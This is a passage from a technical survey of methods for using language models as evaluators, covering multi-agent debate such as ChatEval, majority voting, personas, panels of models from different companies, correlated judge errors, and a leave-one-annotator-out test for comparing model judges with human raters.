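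Neither source fully supports the claim. Karpinska and colleagues did not compare one rater with several, and the instability they found came from runs with three raters per story. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend recruiting several annotators but don't advise them to confer. They also point out that common significance tests assume independent observations, and ratings are no longer independent if annotators discuss a text before rating it.

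The teachers' meeting in the story study is a better precedent for debate. In it, one teacher sometimes had general knowledge that the other lacked. Two instances of one model have the same knowledge, so they can catch each other's slips but are less able to fill gaps in each other's knowledge.

### How a debate runs

Each participant, or agent, is an instance of a model with its own instructions. All the agents in a group run on the same model, either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) or GPT-4. To compare two chatbot answers, ChatEval works as follows:

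1. Each agent receives the question and both answers, with a request to score each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.
2. The prompt also gives the agent a persona: General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist or Scientist.
3. The agents write short messages, which the software adds to the discussion history that other agents receive.
4. After a fixed number of turns, the software takes a majority vote. If the task calls for scores instead of a choice, it averages them. The agents do not have to reach a consensus.

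Chan and colleagues tried three ways of passing messages between agents. In the one-by-one version, each agent reads the earlier messages before writing its own. In simultaneous talk, all the agents reply to the same history and see one another's new messages only in the next round, so the speaking order has no effect. The third version adds another instance that summarises each round for the agents. One-by-one did best with ChatGPT, at 60% accuracy against 55% for each of the others, and became the default, with two agents and two turns. Two agents have a majority only when they agree, so in this default one agent can correct the other's mistake only by persuading it.

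The personas came from a method for evaluating summaries, and some of them fit the new task badly. The General Public prompt describes someone "looking for updates on the investigation", and the News Author prompt requires consistency with "the original article". The test questions covered subjects such as common sense and coding and involved no investigation or article. If these personas improved the verdicts, the expertise they describe is probably not the only reason.

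### A debate about stress

In Chan and colleagues' example, a user asks for the most effective ways to deal with stress. One answer gives seven short tips and the other gives eight, in more detail. Three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, discuss the two answers.

Alice leans towards the longer answer because it adds techniques such as aromatherapy and massage. Bob agrees, but asks whether the shorter one's brevity might be more useful. Carol considers the two equally valuable. In the second round, Alice still leans towards the longer answer, Bob now finds it hard to call either one better, and Carol repeats that they are equal. The final verdict is a tie, which matches the human label.

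A vote after the first round would probably have favoured the longer answer two to one, so the discussion seems to have changed the result. Yet no message identified a mistake in either answer. Bob moved towards a tie because some readers want detail and others want brevity, a difference in taste that Zhang and colleagues found behind many human disagreements about chatbot answers. An agent could say this about almost any two answers of different lengths, even when one is plainly better.

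### Five questions and two

The main test used 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. The human labels came from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). Three of the researchers on that paper judged every pair independently, spending about three minutes on each, and the majority opinion became the gold label. ChatEval's verdicts, reached through debate, were therefore compared with human votes cast without any discussion.

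The same paper introduced a method for improving a model's verdicts, which samples three evaluations from one model and combines them. Chan and colleagues included the method's results in their comparison.

| Evaluator | Questions right, out of 80 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single agent | 43 | 53.8% |
| ChatGPT, three samples combined | 47 | 58.7% |
| ChatGPT, debate | 48 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4, single agent | 49 | 61.3% |
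| GPT-4, three samples combined | 50 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, debate | 51 | 63.8% |
| The three human annotators | 55, 56 and 61 | 68.8%, 70.0% and 76.3% |

With debate, ChatGPT judged five more questions correctly and GPT-4 judged two more. If debate made no real difference, and any verdict it changed was equally likely to become right or wrong, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time, and two would do so half the time. These figures assume that debate only corrected verdicts. It may also have spoiled some and corrected more than the net gain shows, in which case the evidence that debate helps is weaker.

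Debate also needed more computation, since two agents with two turns each write four messages, while a single agent writes one. Combining three samples without debate scored within one question of debate for both models. The prompts differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that the discussion itself added little.

The human accuracy figures are inflated because each annotator's vote helped decide the gold label. When a question has a majority label, at least two of the three annotators must match it. If every question had one, their average accuracy could not fall below 66.7%, and it was 71.7%. Comparing each annotator with the other two would have been a fairer test of how far ChatEval fell short of a person.

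Chan and colleagues also tested ChatEval on 60 conversations, each with replies from six systems. The table shows Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, between its scores and human ratings.

| Quality | ChatGPT, single | ChatGPT, debate | GPT-4, single | GPT-4, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.532 | 0.630 |
| Coherence | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.619 |
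| Engagingness | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Groundedness | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.544 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.684 |

Three of the eight correlations fell, and ChatGPT's average hardly changed. The clearest gain was in GPT-4's correlation on naturalness. A survey, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), reports that ChatEval improved on single-agent prompting by roughly 10–16%. Those percentages match the ChatEval paper's comparison with G-Eval, an earlier scoring method that also uses GPT-4. Compared with the paper's own single GPT-4 agent, debate raised the average correlation by only 3–4%.

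### One persona for everybody

To test whether the personas mattered, Chan and colleagues gave both ChatGPT agents the same role, "Annotator". Accuracy dropped from 60.0% to 53.8%, the same as the single agent's score. They concluded that diverse roles are essential.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Chan and colleagues had set the models' temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from their replies. Two agents with the same role therefore had almost no reason to differ, except that one of them spoke second. Giving them different personas changed the perspective they were supposed to take, but it also made their replies vary, which random sampling could have done more simply. A run with identical roles and a higher temperature would have separated the effect of perspective from the effect of variation. The difference is again five questions out of 80.

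Accuracy rose with more agents, peaking at 62.5% with three or four, then fell with five. Extra turns brought no clear improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that the growing discussion history may have made the task harder for the model. These comparisons are too small to show which number of agents is best. The paper reports 60% for three agents taking two turns one by one in its test of message passing, and 62.5% for what looks like the same set-up in its test of group size. The two results differ by two questions, which is also how much GPT-4 gained from debating.

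### Debate and voting at the same cost

A fair test of debate compares it with an alternative that uses the same number of model responses. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that ChatEval and other early debate studies did not do this. The usual alternative is self-consistency, which means asking the same model the same question several times, with some randomness and without showing it the other answers, and then taking the most common answer.

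In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with voting on 23 models, using questions on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic subjects and common sense. In the debates, three agents wrote three rounds of answers, and in the vote the model answered nine times independently. Average accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote. Debate was significantly worse than the vote on the common-sense questions and about equal on the rest. It also processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because the agents reread one another's answers in each round.

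*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers an explanation by modeling debate as a martingale, a process with no tendency to move up or down. In this model, a round of discussion doesn't, on average, bring the agents closer to the right answer. On this account, most of the benefit comes from voting on several initial answers.

The transcripts Ferreira and colleagues examined fit this theory only roughly. Agents changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, mostly in the first exchange, and groups running on a single model overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities. Debate therefore does correct errors, but when one mistaken agent adopts the answer of two others, a vote would have produced the same verdict without the debate.

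Debate is sometimes more accurate than a majority vote. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product attributes that listings did not state. Two agents debating for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote, when each method used ten model calls per item. The gap was wider for household products, at 85.8% against 83.2%. Debate may suit tasks like this one, where an agent can point to a clue that another has missed.

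Unlike these tasks, judging the quality of a text often has no right answer. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the most extensive comparison of judging methods in *ReIFE*. They tested 15 ways of asking a model to pick the better of two responses, using 25 open models and 1,030 pairs with human labels. One method was a ChatEval-style debate between several roles, for which they wrote their own prompts.

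| Method | Agreement with human labels | Self-agreement when the order of responses changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 66.2% | 0.46 |
| Majority of nine reasoned verdicts | 66.2% | 0.45 |
| Role debate, one round | 62.4% | 0.31 |
| Role debate, two rounds | 62.3% | 0.30 |
| Judging both orders, then resolving any conflict | 66.8% | 0.87 |

The self-agreement column uses Krippendorff's alpha. Debate made verdicts less accurate and less stable than a single plain request. Voting did not improve on the plain request either, so discussion is not the only problem. The loss from debate was much smaller with the strongest models. With the best model for each set of pairs, two rounds of debate scored 84.1% and the plain request 84.8%. The method in the last row targets one known weakness, the tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second, and was slightly more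 accurate than the plain request. Its self-agreement is high partly because the model sees its verdicts for both orders before deciding.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked verdicts round by round, using two of ChatEval's roles. The General Public agent gives a verdict, the Critic challenges it and offers its own, and the General Public agent then keeps or changes its verdict. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles, swapping the order of the two answers left the verdict unchanged in 79.3% of cases before the debate, but only 66.7% after one round. With a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 in both roles, the figure fell from 77.2% to 69.6% and had barely risen again after three rounds. Padding one answer with extra text also changed more verdicts once the debate had begun than before it.

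Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying the model's biases, but their measure counts every changed verdict, so a debate that only made the verdicts more random would also lower it. A critic instructed to disagree could easily have that effect. Either way, the results became less stable, which is the problem ChatEval was designed to solve.

Two further studies of judging found no benefit from debate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models decide whether solutions to problems were correct, given the reference answer. Three instances of Qwen3-4B debating for up to five rounds were right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for one instance alone. The researchers think a right-or-wrong verdict gives agents little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread from one to the next. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, debate matched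 human ratings about as well as majority voting did, although the agents ran on three different models.

A developer who can collect several responses per text should therefore start with independent verdicts in both orders. These take less computation than a debate and show how often the model's verdicts conflict. In a debate, an agent may agree because the argument is good or because another agent spoke first. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that debating agents often converged on similar answers even when the researchers tried to make them differ.

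### Whether a persona is a perspective

Chan and colleagues justify the personas with the saying that a thousand people see a thousand Hamlets. But their test could not show whether the personas read like different people, because it measured agreement with the majority of three AI researchers. A Psychologist agent that judged exactly like a real psychologist could score worse for it if psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what makes a good answer. Nobody collected ratings from psychologists, scientists or critics for comparison. Occupation may also predict taste poorly, as it did among the essay readers of 1961.

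Researchers have made such comparisons for demographic personas, where the model answers as, say, an older woman. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses texts that many people rated after stating their gender, age, race and education, so a model's ratings in the role of a man can be compared with the actual spread of men's ratings of the same Reddit comment. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that persona prompts often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. It recommends using some human ratings to correct the model's estimates, and collecting more of them from the groups the model represents worst.

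Developers also have to choose how to word a persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) gathered prompts from 47 earlier papers and found that they varied in how they assigned the model a role and how they indicated the person's background. Two developers who want the same group's opinion could therefore write quite different prompts.

Personas may not produce much disagreement. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 extreme ones, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how differently each model represented them internally. For each model, they then assembled trios ranging from near-duplicates to the most dissimilar. The more dissimilar trios did not disagree more in their first answers. All the persona teams tended to do worse than a debate without personas. The near-duplicates did worst, losing 7.3 percentage points on common-sense questions, while more varied trios lost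 less. These were small models solving problems, and some personas, such as the Zen master, were poorly suited to arithmetic, so personas might do less harm when the task is to judge prose.

Laddha and colleagues gave judges six personas, such as Strict, Lenient and Safety. When Qwen3-14B gave quick verdicts, its accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points between personas, though they may still have changed which mistakes it made. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B varied by 10.5 points, mainly because the Lenient persona made it accept wrong solutions.

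Personas are a poor substitute for people partly because every sample from one model has the same taste. Repeated sampling reduces only the model's momentary error, and a persona probably adds a slant to the model's taste without replacing it. In the earlier worked example, going from one annotator to nine cut the risk of picking the wrong system from 31% to 7%. Suppose one model replaces the annotators and takes on nine personas, each adding an independent slant half as large as the typical variation between people. Averaging removes most of the slants but leaves the model's taste, so the panel still picks the wrong system 31% of the time.

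Real personas might do better than this if they shifted the model's judgments in directions that happened to cancel its bias. A developer would need human ratings to know whether this happened.

Personas can still be useful as reminders. A Critic prompt directs the model's attention to wording, and a Scientist prompt might lead it to check the reasoning. But a developer can ask for those checks directly. When Liu and colleagues had a model list the criteria that mattered for each request and then apply them, agreement with human labels rose from 66.2% to 67.1%, without roles or debate.

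## Panels of different models vote on a verdict

Copies of one model have the same preferences, whether they debate, as in ChatEval, or vote independently. Models from different companies might have different preferences, which would partly cancel out, as those of independent human annotators do when their ratings are averaged. How much they cancel out depends on how much the models really differ.

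### Three small models in place of GPT-4

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed a panel of three small models, namely Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged without seeing the others' verdicts. The majority decided whether an answer was right or wrong. When the models compared chatbot answers on a five-point scale, the researchers averaged the scores because three judges often had no majority.

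In the main test, systems answered factual questions and human annotators decided whether each answer contained the reference answer, which is closer to marking a quiz than to judging prose. The table gives Cohen's kappa between those annotators and each judge on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
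| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, on all three sets. But it never led its own best member by more than 0.014, and on HotpotQA Haiku did slightly better alone. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was largely due to the prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

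On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the panel ranked about 89% of pairs of systems in the same order as the site's visitors did, compared with about 83% for GPT-4. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper. Its three models together cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30.

Verga and colleagues also wanted to reduce judges' bias toward their own model family. On one set of questions, every model that served as a judge and was also evaluated received its highest score from itself. The gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less from system to system, with the differences having a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

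A panel dilutes a judge's preference for its own model family but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges adds 6 points to its own family's score and the others add nothing, the average is still 2 points too high. A system whose maker has no model on the panel gets no such boost. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found own-family preference in all four families it tested, and linked much of it to the probability the judge model assigns to the text.

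Researchers still use the 2024 panel's design, but with stronger models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score ten models' diagnoses for 300 patients, for a total of more than 10,000 evaluations. The three judges agreed closely with each other and fairly well with panels of human experts, but they were consistently stricter than the experts. The researchers therefore calibrated the judges' scores against 300 expert scores.

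*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested committees that accept a database query only if every judge approves it. This rule rejects more bad queries, but also more good ones. If five independent judges each approve 95% of good queries, the committee rejects 23% of them.

### What another judge adds

Suppose that all judges' errors vary by the same amount, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average error of n judges then has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single judge. For independent judges, the variance would be one divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

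effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of 32 judges counts as 32 independent judges if the correlation r is 0, but as only about 1.9 (32/16.5) if r is 0.5. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5 no panel counts as more than two independent judges. The factor 1 + (n − 1)r also explains the false findings in Steen and Markert's simulations.

In the earlier worked example, nine independent annotators cut the risk of naming the wrong system from 31% to 7%. Nine model judges whose judgments vary as much as people's, but have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, would cut it only to 25%. Thirty-two such judges would cut it to 24%.

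The formula assumes that all judges have equal weight and equal error variance, and that errors are equally correlated for every pair of judges. In practice, researchers use the average correlation across pairs. The formula also requires a correct answer for each item, because errors can't be measured without one. It describes the variance of an average, so it cannot predict how often a majority vote will be right.

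### Nine judges worth two

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that different companies' models make the same mistakes. The study examined multiple-choice answers by 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

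Shared errors may also partly explain why judges favour models from their own family. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, and the majority label among each item's 100 human labels counted as correct. Two parts, MNLI and SNLI, consist of sentence pairs like those described earlier. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

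On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On the other two parts, they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More complex ways of weighting the votes hardly helped.

Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 people's answers to each item. By the same formula, those ten were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, even though the draws were independent. The labels look correlated because people disagree more on some items than on others, so errors cluster on those items. The nine models' value of about two votes should therefore be compared with the four to six votes of ten human labels, rather than with nine. But differences in human disagreement don't explain most of the models' correlation. When Kohli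 shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation on MNLI fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

Stronger models also have this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several panels to choose the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs, which had known labels.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote accuracy |
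|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with an effective number of 1.41 judges was right far more often than the panel of ten small judges, whose effective number was 3.75. The small judges tied on 13% of pairs, which counted as errors, but the gap is still large after allowing for those ties. Effective number alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a panel.

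The correlation of 0.56 may also overstate how alike the three strong models are. When a benchmark's label is wrong, all the judges who choose correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes on 6% of pairs, and 2% of the labels are wrong. Their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.21, although they share no weakness. For judges who are wrong 35% of the time, the same faulty labels would add less than 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation for the ten weak judges, but that does little to rule out a larger effect for strong ones.

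Significance tests that ignore the correlation exaggerate the evidence from model judges too. On one type of question, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs with ten votes each. A test that counted the 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference in 79% of the draws, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

### Thirty-two judges measured against people

Both studies count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with a single label, which seems harsh on an item where 55% of people give one answer and 45% another. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead compared judges with the full distribution of human answers. They used 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI.

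Suppose 60% of people say that a sentence follows, 30% that the question is open, and 10% that the sentence is contradicted. A judge that answers "open" and one that answers "contradicted" are both simply wrong under the usual scoring. Li and colleagues record that they depart from the human answers in different directions. Their measure of diversity has four steps:

1. Write each judge's answer as 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others, and subtract the human shares.
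2. For each pair of judges, calculate how closely these deviations align over all the items, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.
3. Square the alignments, average them, and put the result in place of r in the formula.
4. Simulate panels of people by drawing labels from the human shares, and find the size of panel that gives the same value.

A second measure is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would, on average, match the human shares as closely as the panel's do. If all 32 models answer "follows" in the example, the squared distance between their shares and the human ones is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The expected squared distance is 0.54 for one random person and 0.54/m for m people. The unanimous panel therefore matches the human shares about as closely as two people would, since 0.54/0.26 is about 2.

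The table compares the measures. The last column comes from a further test on 1,000 online comments, which people and a slightly different set of 32 models had rated for toxicity.

| Value of 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from right-or-wrong errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| People with equally diverse answers | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |
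| People who match the human shares equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |

Much of the increase in the second row comes from squaring the correlations, which turns 0.45 into 0.20. Squaring the correlations between right-or-wrong errors already raises the MNLI figure from 1.97 to 3.54, before the human shares enter the calculation. Squaring also discards the sign, so two judges who err in opposite directions count as redundant even though their errors cancel in an average. By this measure, a panel can therefore become more diverse while its answers move further from people's.

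The third row is easier to use. The label shares from 32 models tell a developer about as much about how people would divide over a text as asking two to four people would, or fewer than two for toxicity. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar models would raise the ChaosNLI figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. They caution that none of these numbers is a general rate for replacing people with models.

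### The case for a panel

A panel usually does better than its typical member. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI and their majority vote scored 72.0%. Voting among Li and colleagues' 32 judges improved on the average model by 2.6, 5.3 and 2.4 percentage points on the three tasks.

Panels usually do worse than the best single judge. Kohli's panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on MNLI but lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other tasks. However, a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and the best judge varies by task. Of the 32 models, Grok 4.6 agreed with people least on MNLI and most on AlphaNLI. When a developer has no labels for the task, using a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge.

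Using different models also helps more than running one model repeatedly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated runs of the same Qwen3 judge. Five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that scores varied about 15 times as much between five different judges as between two runs of one judge. Some of that variation may only reflect some judges scoring more harshly than others.

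For questions with checkable answers, one judge may be enough to rank systems. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with detailed marking criteria, compared the rankings that each of five judges would have produced alone. No system moved more than five places, and none of the top eight moved more than three. The judges agreed least on subjective categories, where a panel would be more useful.

Panels can also show which verdicts to distrust. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions. The resulting 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Yet an expert review found that none of 100 items needed correcting when the judges unanimously agreed with the original label, compared with 12 of 300 when the judges were divided.

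Unanimity is less reassuring on harder tasks. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items they all agreed on. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict which of two designs real users would respond to better. Judges using different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the actual outcomes.

How the organiser pools the scores also matters. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, point out that some failures differ greatly from random error. A judge may return a garbled reply that the software records as zero, which happened on up to a third of items for the smallest of their 13 models. If three judges give 4, 4 and 0, the average is 2.7 and the median is 4. When judges score several qualities at once, *RoPoLL* recommends the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance to all the judges'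 scores. It withstood deliberately introduced failures much better than averaging did. But if most of the judges share a bias, the median will also be biased.

### Making the judges differ

Choosing judges from different companies, the obvious way to get different training data, helps only a little. Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Li and colleagues compared random panels of nine with panels that took at most one model per company. The limit raised median diversity by about 0.1 people on two tasks and not at all on the third. Scarinci and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit. Three model families with one prompt were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

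Different companies may train their models on much the same text, so company names are a poor guide to how much the training data differ. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different data, which would test the effect of the data directly.

Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and small open models, but adding the small ones did not produce the most accurate vote. Choosing models that complement one another looks more promising. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The best replacements raised diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed models ranked among the top six and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, so the gain came from dropping strong judges that duplicated one another.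 However, the researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain in accuracy could shrink or vanish on new ones.

Giving each judge different criteria is largely untested. Rewording the prompt changes little, since Kohli's average correlation stayed at 0.39 with a new wording. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. But a reworded prompt still asks the same question, whereas with different criteria one judge could check facts while another considers only whether the text answers the request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a reason to try this. On several items, five different judges all chose the top level for coherence, worded as "fully clear and internally consistent throughout", where people had chosen the level below. The paper suggests that the absolute wording may be the cause, but does not test whether changing it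 would help.

Adding a person to a panel of models is the best-supported way to diversify its errors, though the evidence comes from images rather than text. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models judged whether images were real or synthetic. Correlations in correctness were 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. With typical values of 0.75 and 0.30, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent judges, and two models plus a person are equivalent to 1.6.

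That person may struggle to argue the models out of their verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) grouped one person with two model judges, one primed with sound beliefs and one with mistaken beliefs. Among people who also started with mistaken beliefs, accuracy rose from 33% to 42% over the debate and the discussion that followed. The models' accuracy did not change significantly during the discussion, and those primed with mistaken beliefs reported confidence above 84 out of 100 while answering fewer than a third of the questions correctly. In a majority vote, two such models would outvote the person whenever they made the same mistake. Instead of giving the person a vote, an organiser could send them the items on which the models disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because the models may share an error.

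## Testing a model judge against people who disagree

An 80% agreement rate between a model judge and people does not by itself show that the judge can replace human raters. If people agree with one another only 75% of the time, 80% may be as good as any rater could manage, but if they agree 95% of the time, it is poor. If one person supplied all the labels, the rate measures only how well the judge matches that person.

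In an invented example, three people and a model judge each label the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often each of them matches four possible standards.

| Labels treated as correct | Judge | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's | 72% | – | 68% | 74% |
| Annotator 2's | 76% | 68% | – | 82% |
| Annotator 3's | 80% | 74% | 82% | – |
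| The majority's | 82% | 80% | 88% | 94% |

A team that requires 75% accuracy would reject this judge if it had hired only Annotator 1, but would accept the judge if it had hired either of the others instead. The choice of annotator pool can also change how well a judge scores, as it did for the judges that agreed more with MultiPref's crowd workers than with its experts.

On average, the three people agree with one another 75% of the time and the judge agrees with them 76% of the time, so it does about as well as a person. Each person's own vote counts toward the majority label, which inflates the people's scores against that label, as in the ChatEval comparison. The judge therefore seems to do worse than two of the three on that measure.

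### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this inflation by comparing the judge with one person at a time, using only the other people's labels as the standard. Their test has six steps:

1. Have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts, and run the judge on those texts.
2. Leave out one annotator. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the judge's label, and the share who chose the left-out person's label. Numerical ratings use the distance between scores instead.
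3. Count how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a cost allowance. Because a model is cheaper than a person, it can be slightly worse and still be worth using. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
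5. Repeat this for every annotator, and make the significance thresholds stricter to allow for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the judge beats. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The next table applies the test to the invented example, with an allowance of 0.1.

| Annotator left out | Judge matches the others better | Annotator matches the others better | Ties | p-value | Threshold | Judge wins? |
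|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 77 | 0.0003 | 0.009 | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 83 | 0.005 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.043 | 0.027 | No |

Most replies produce ties. With two possible labels, the judge and the left-out person can score differently only when they choose different labels and the other two annotators agree with each other. The 8 in every row refers to the same eight replies, on which all three people agreed with each other but not with the judge.

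The thresholds come from the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which divides the usual 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. The result, 0.027, is the threshold for the largest p-value. The threshold for the middle p-value is two-thirds of that, and the threshold for the smallest is one-third. The judge would also have beaten Annotator 3 without this correction, but its winning rate of two out of three is still enough to pass.

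The judge passes only because of the cost allowance. With an allowance of 0.05, it would beat only Annotator 1 and fail, and with no allowance it would beat nobody. Passing therefore means the judge is probably not much worse than most of the annotators, though it may not be better than any of them.

To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's shares from step 3 over all the annotators. This judge gets 0.92. Ties count in a judge's favour, so even one that flipped a coin would get about 0.69 on the same replies.

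### Why one annotator is not enough

If only one person has labelled the texts, leaving that person out leaves no standard to compare the judge with. With two annotators, the standard is whichever person remains, so the result depends heavily on that person's habits. With three, there can at least be a consensus.

Husain and Shankar recommend relying on a single trusted expert, and Calderon and colleagues offer a variant of their test for teams that do. The team treats the expert's labels as correct, recruits several less qualified people, and tests whether the model judge matches the expert better than the recruits do. This can show that the model is a better stand-in for the expert than a new recruit, but the test can't detect the expert's biases, and almost any judge can pass if the recruits are careless.

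### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only four of the models could process the images in the last two datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Choose the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
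| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Identify sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer a review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
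| Lesion | Describe features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

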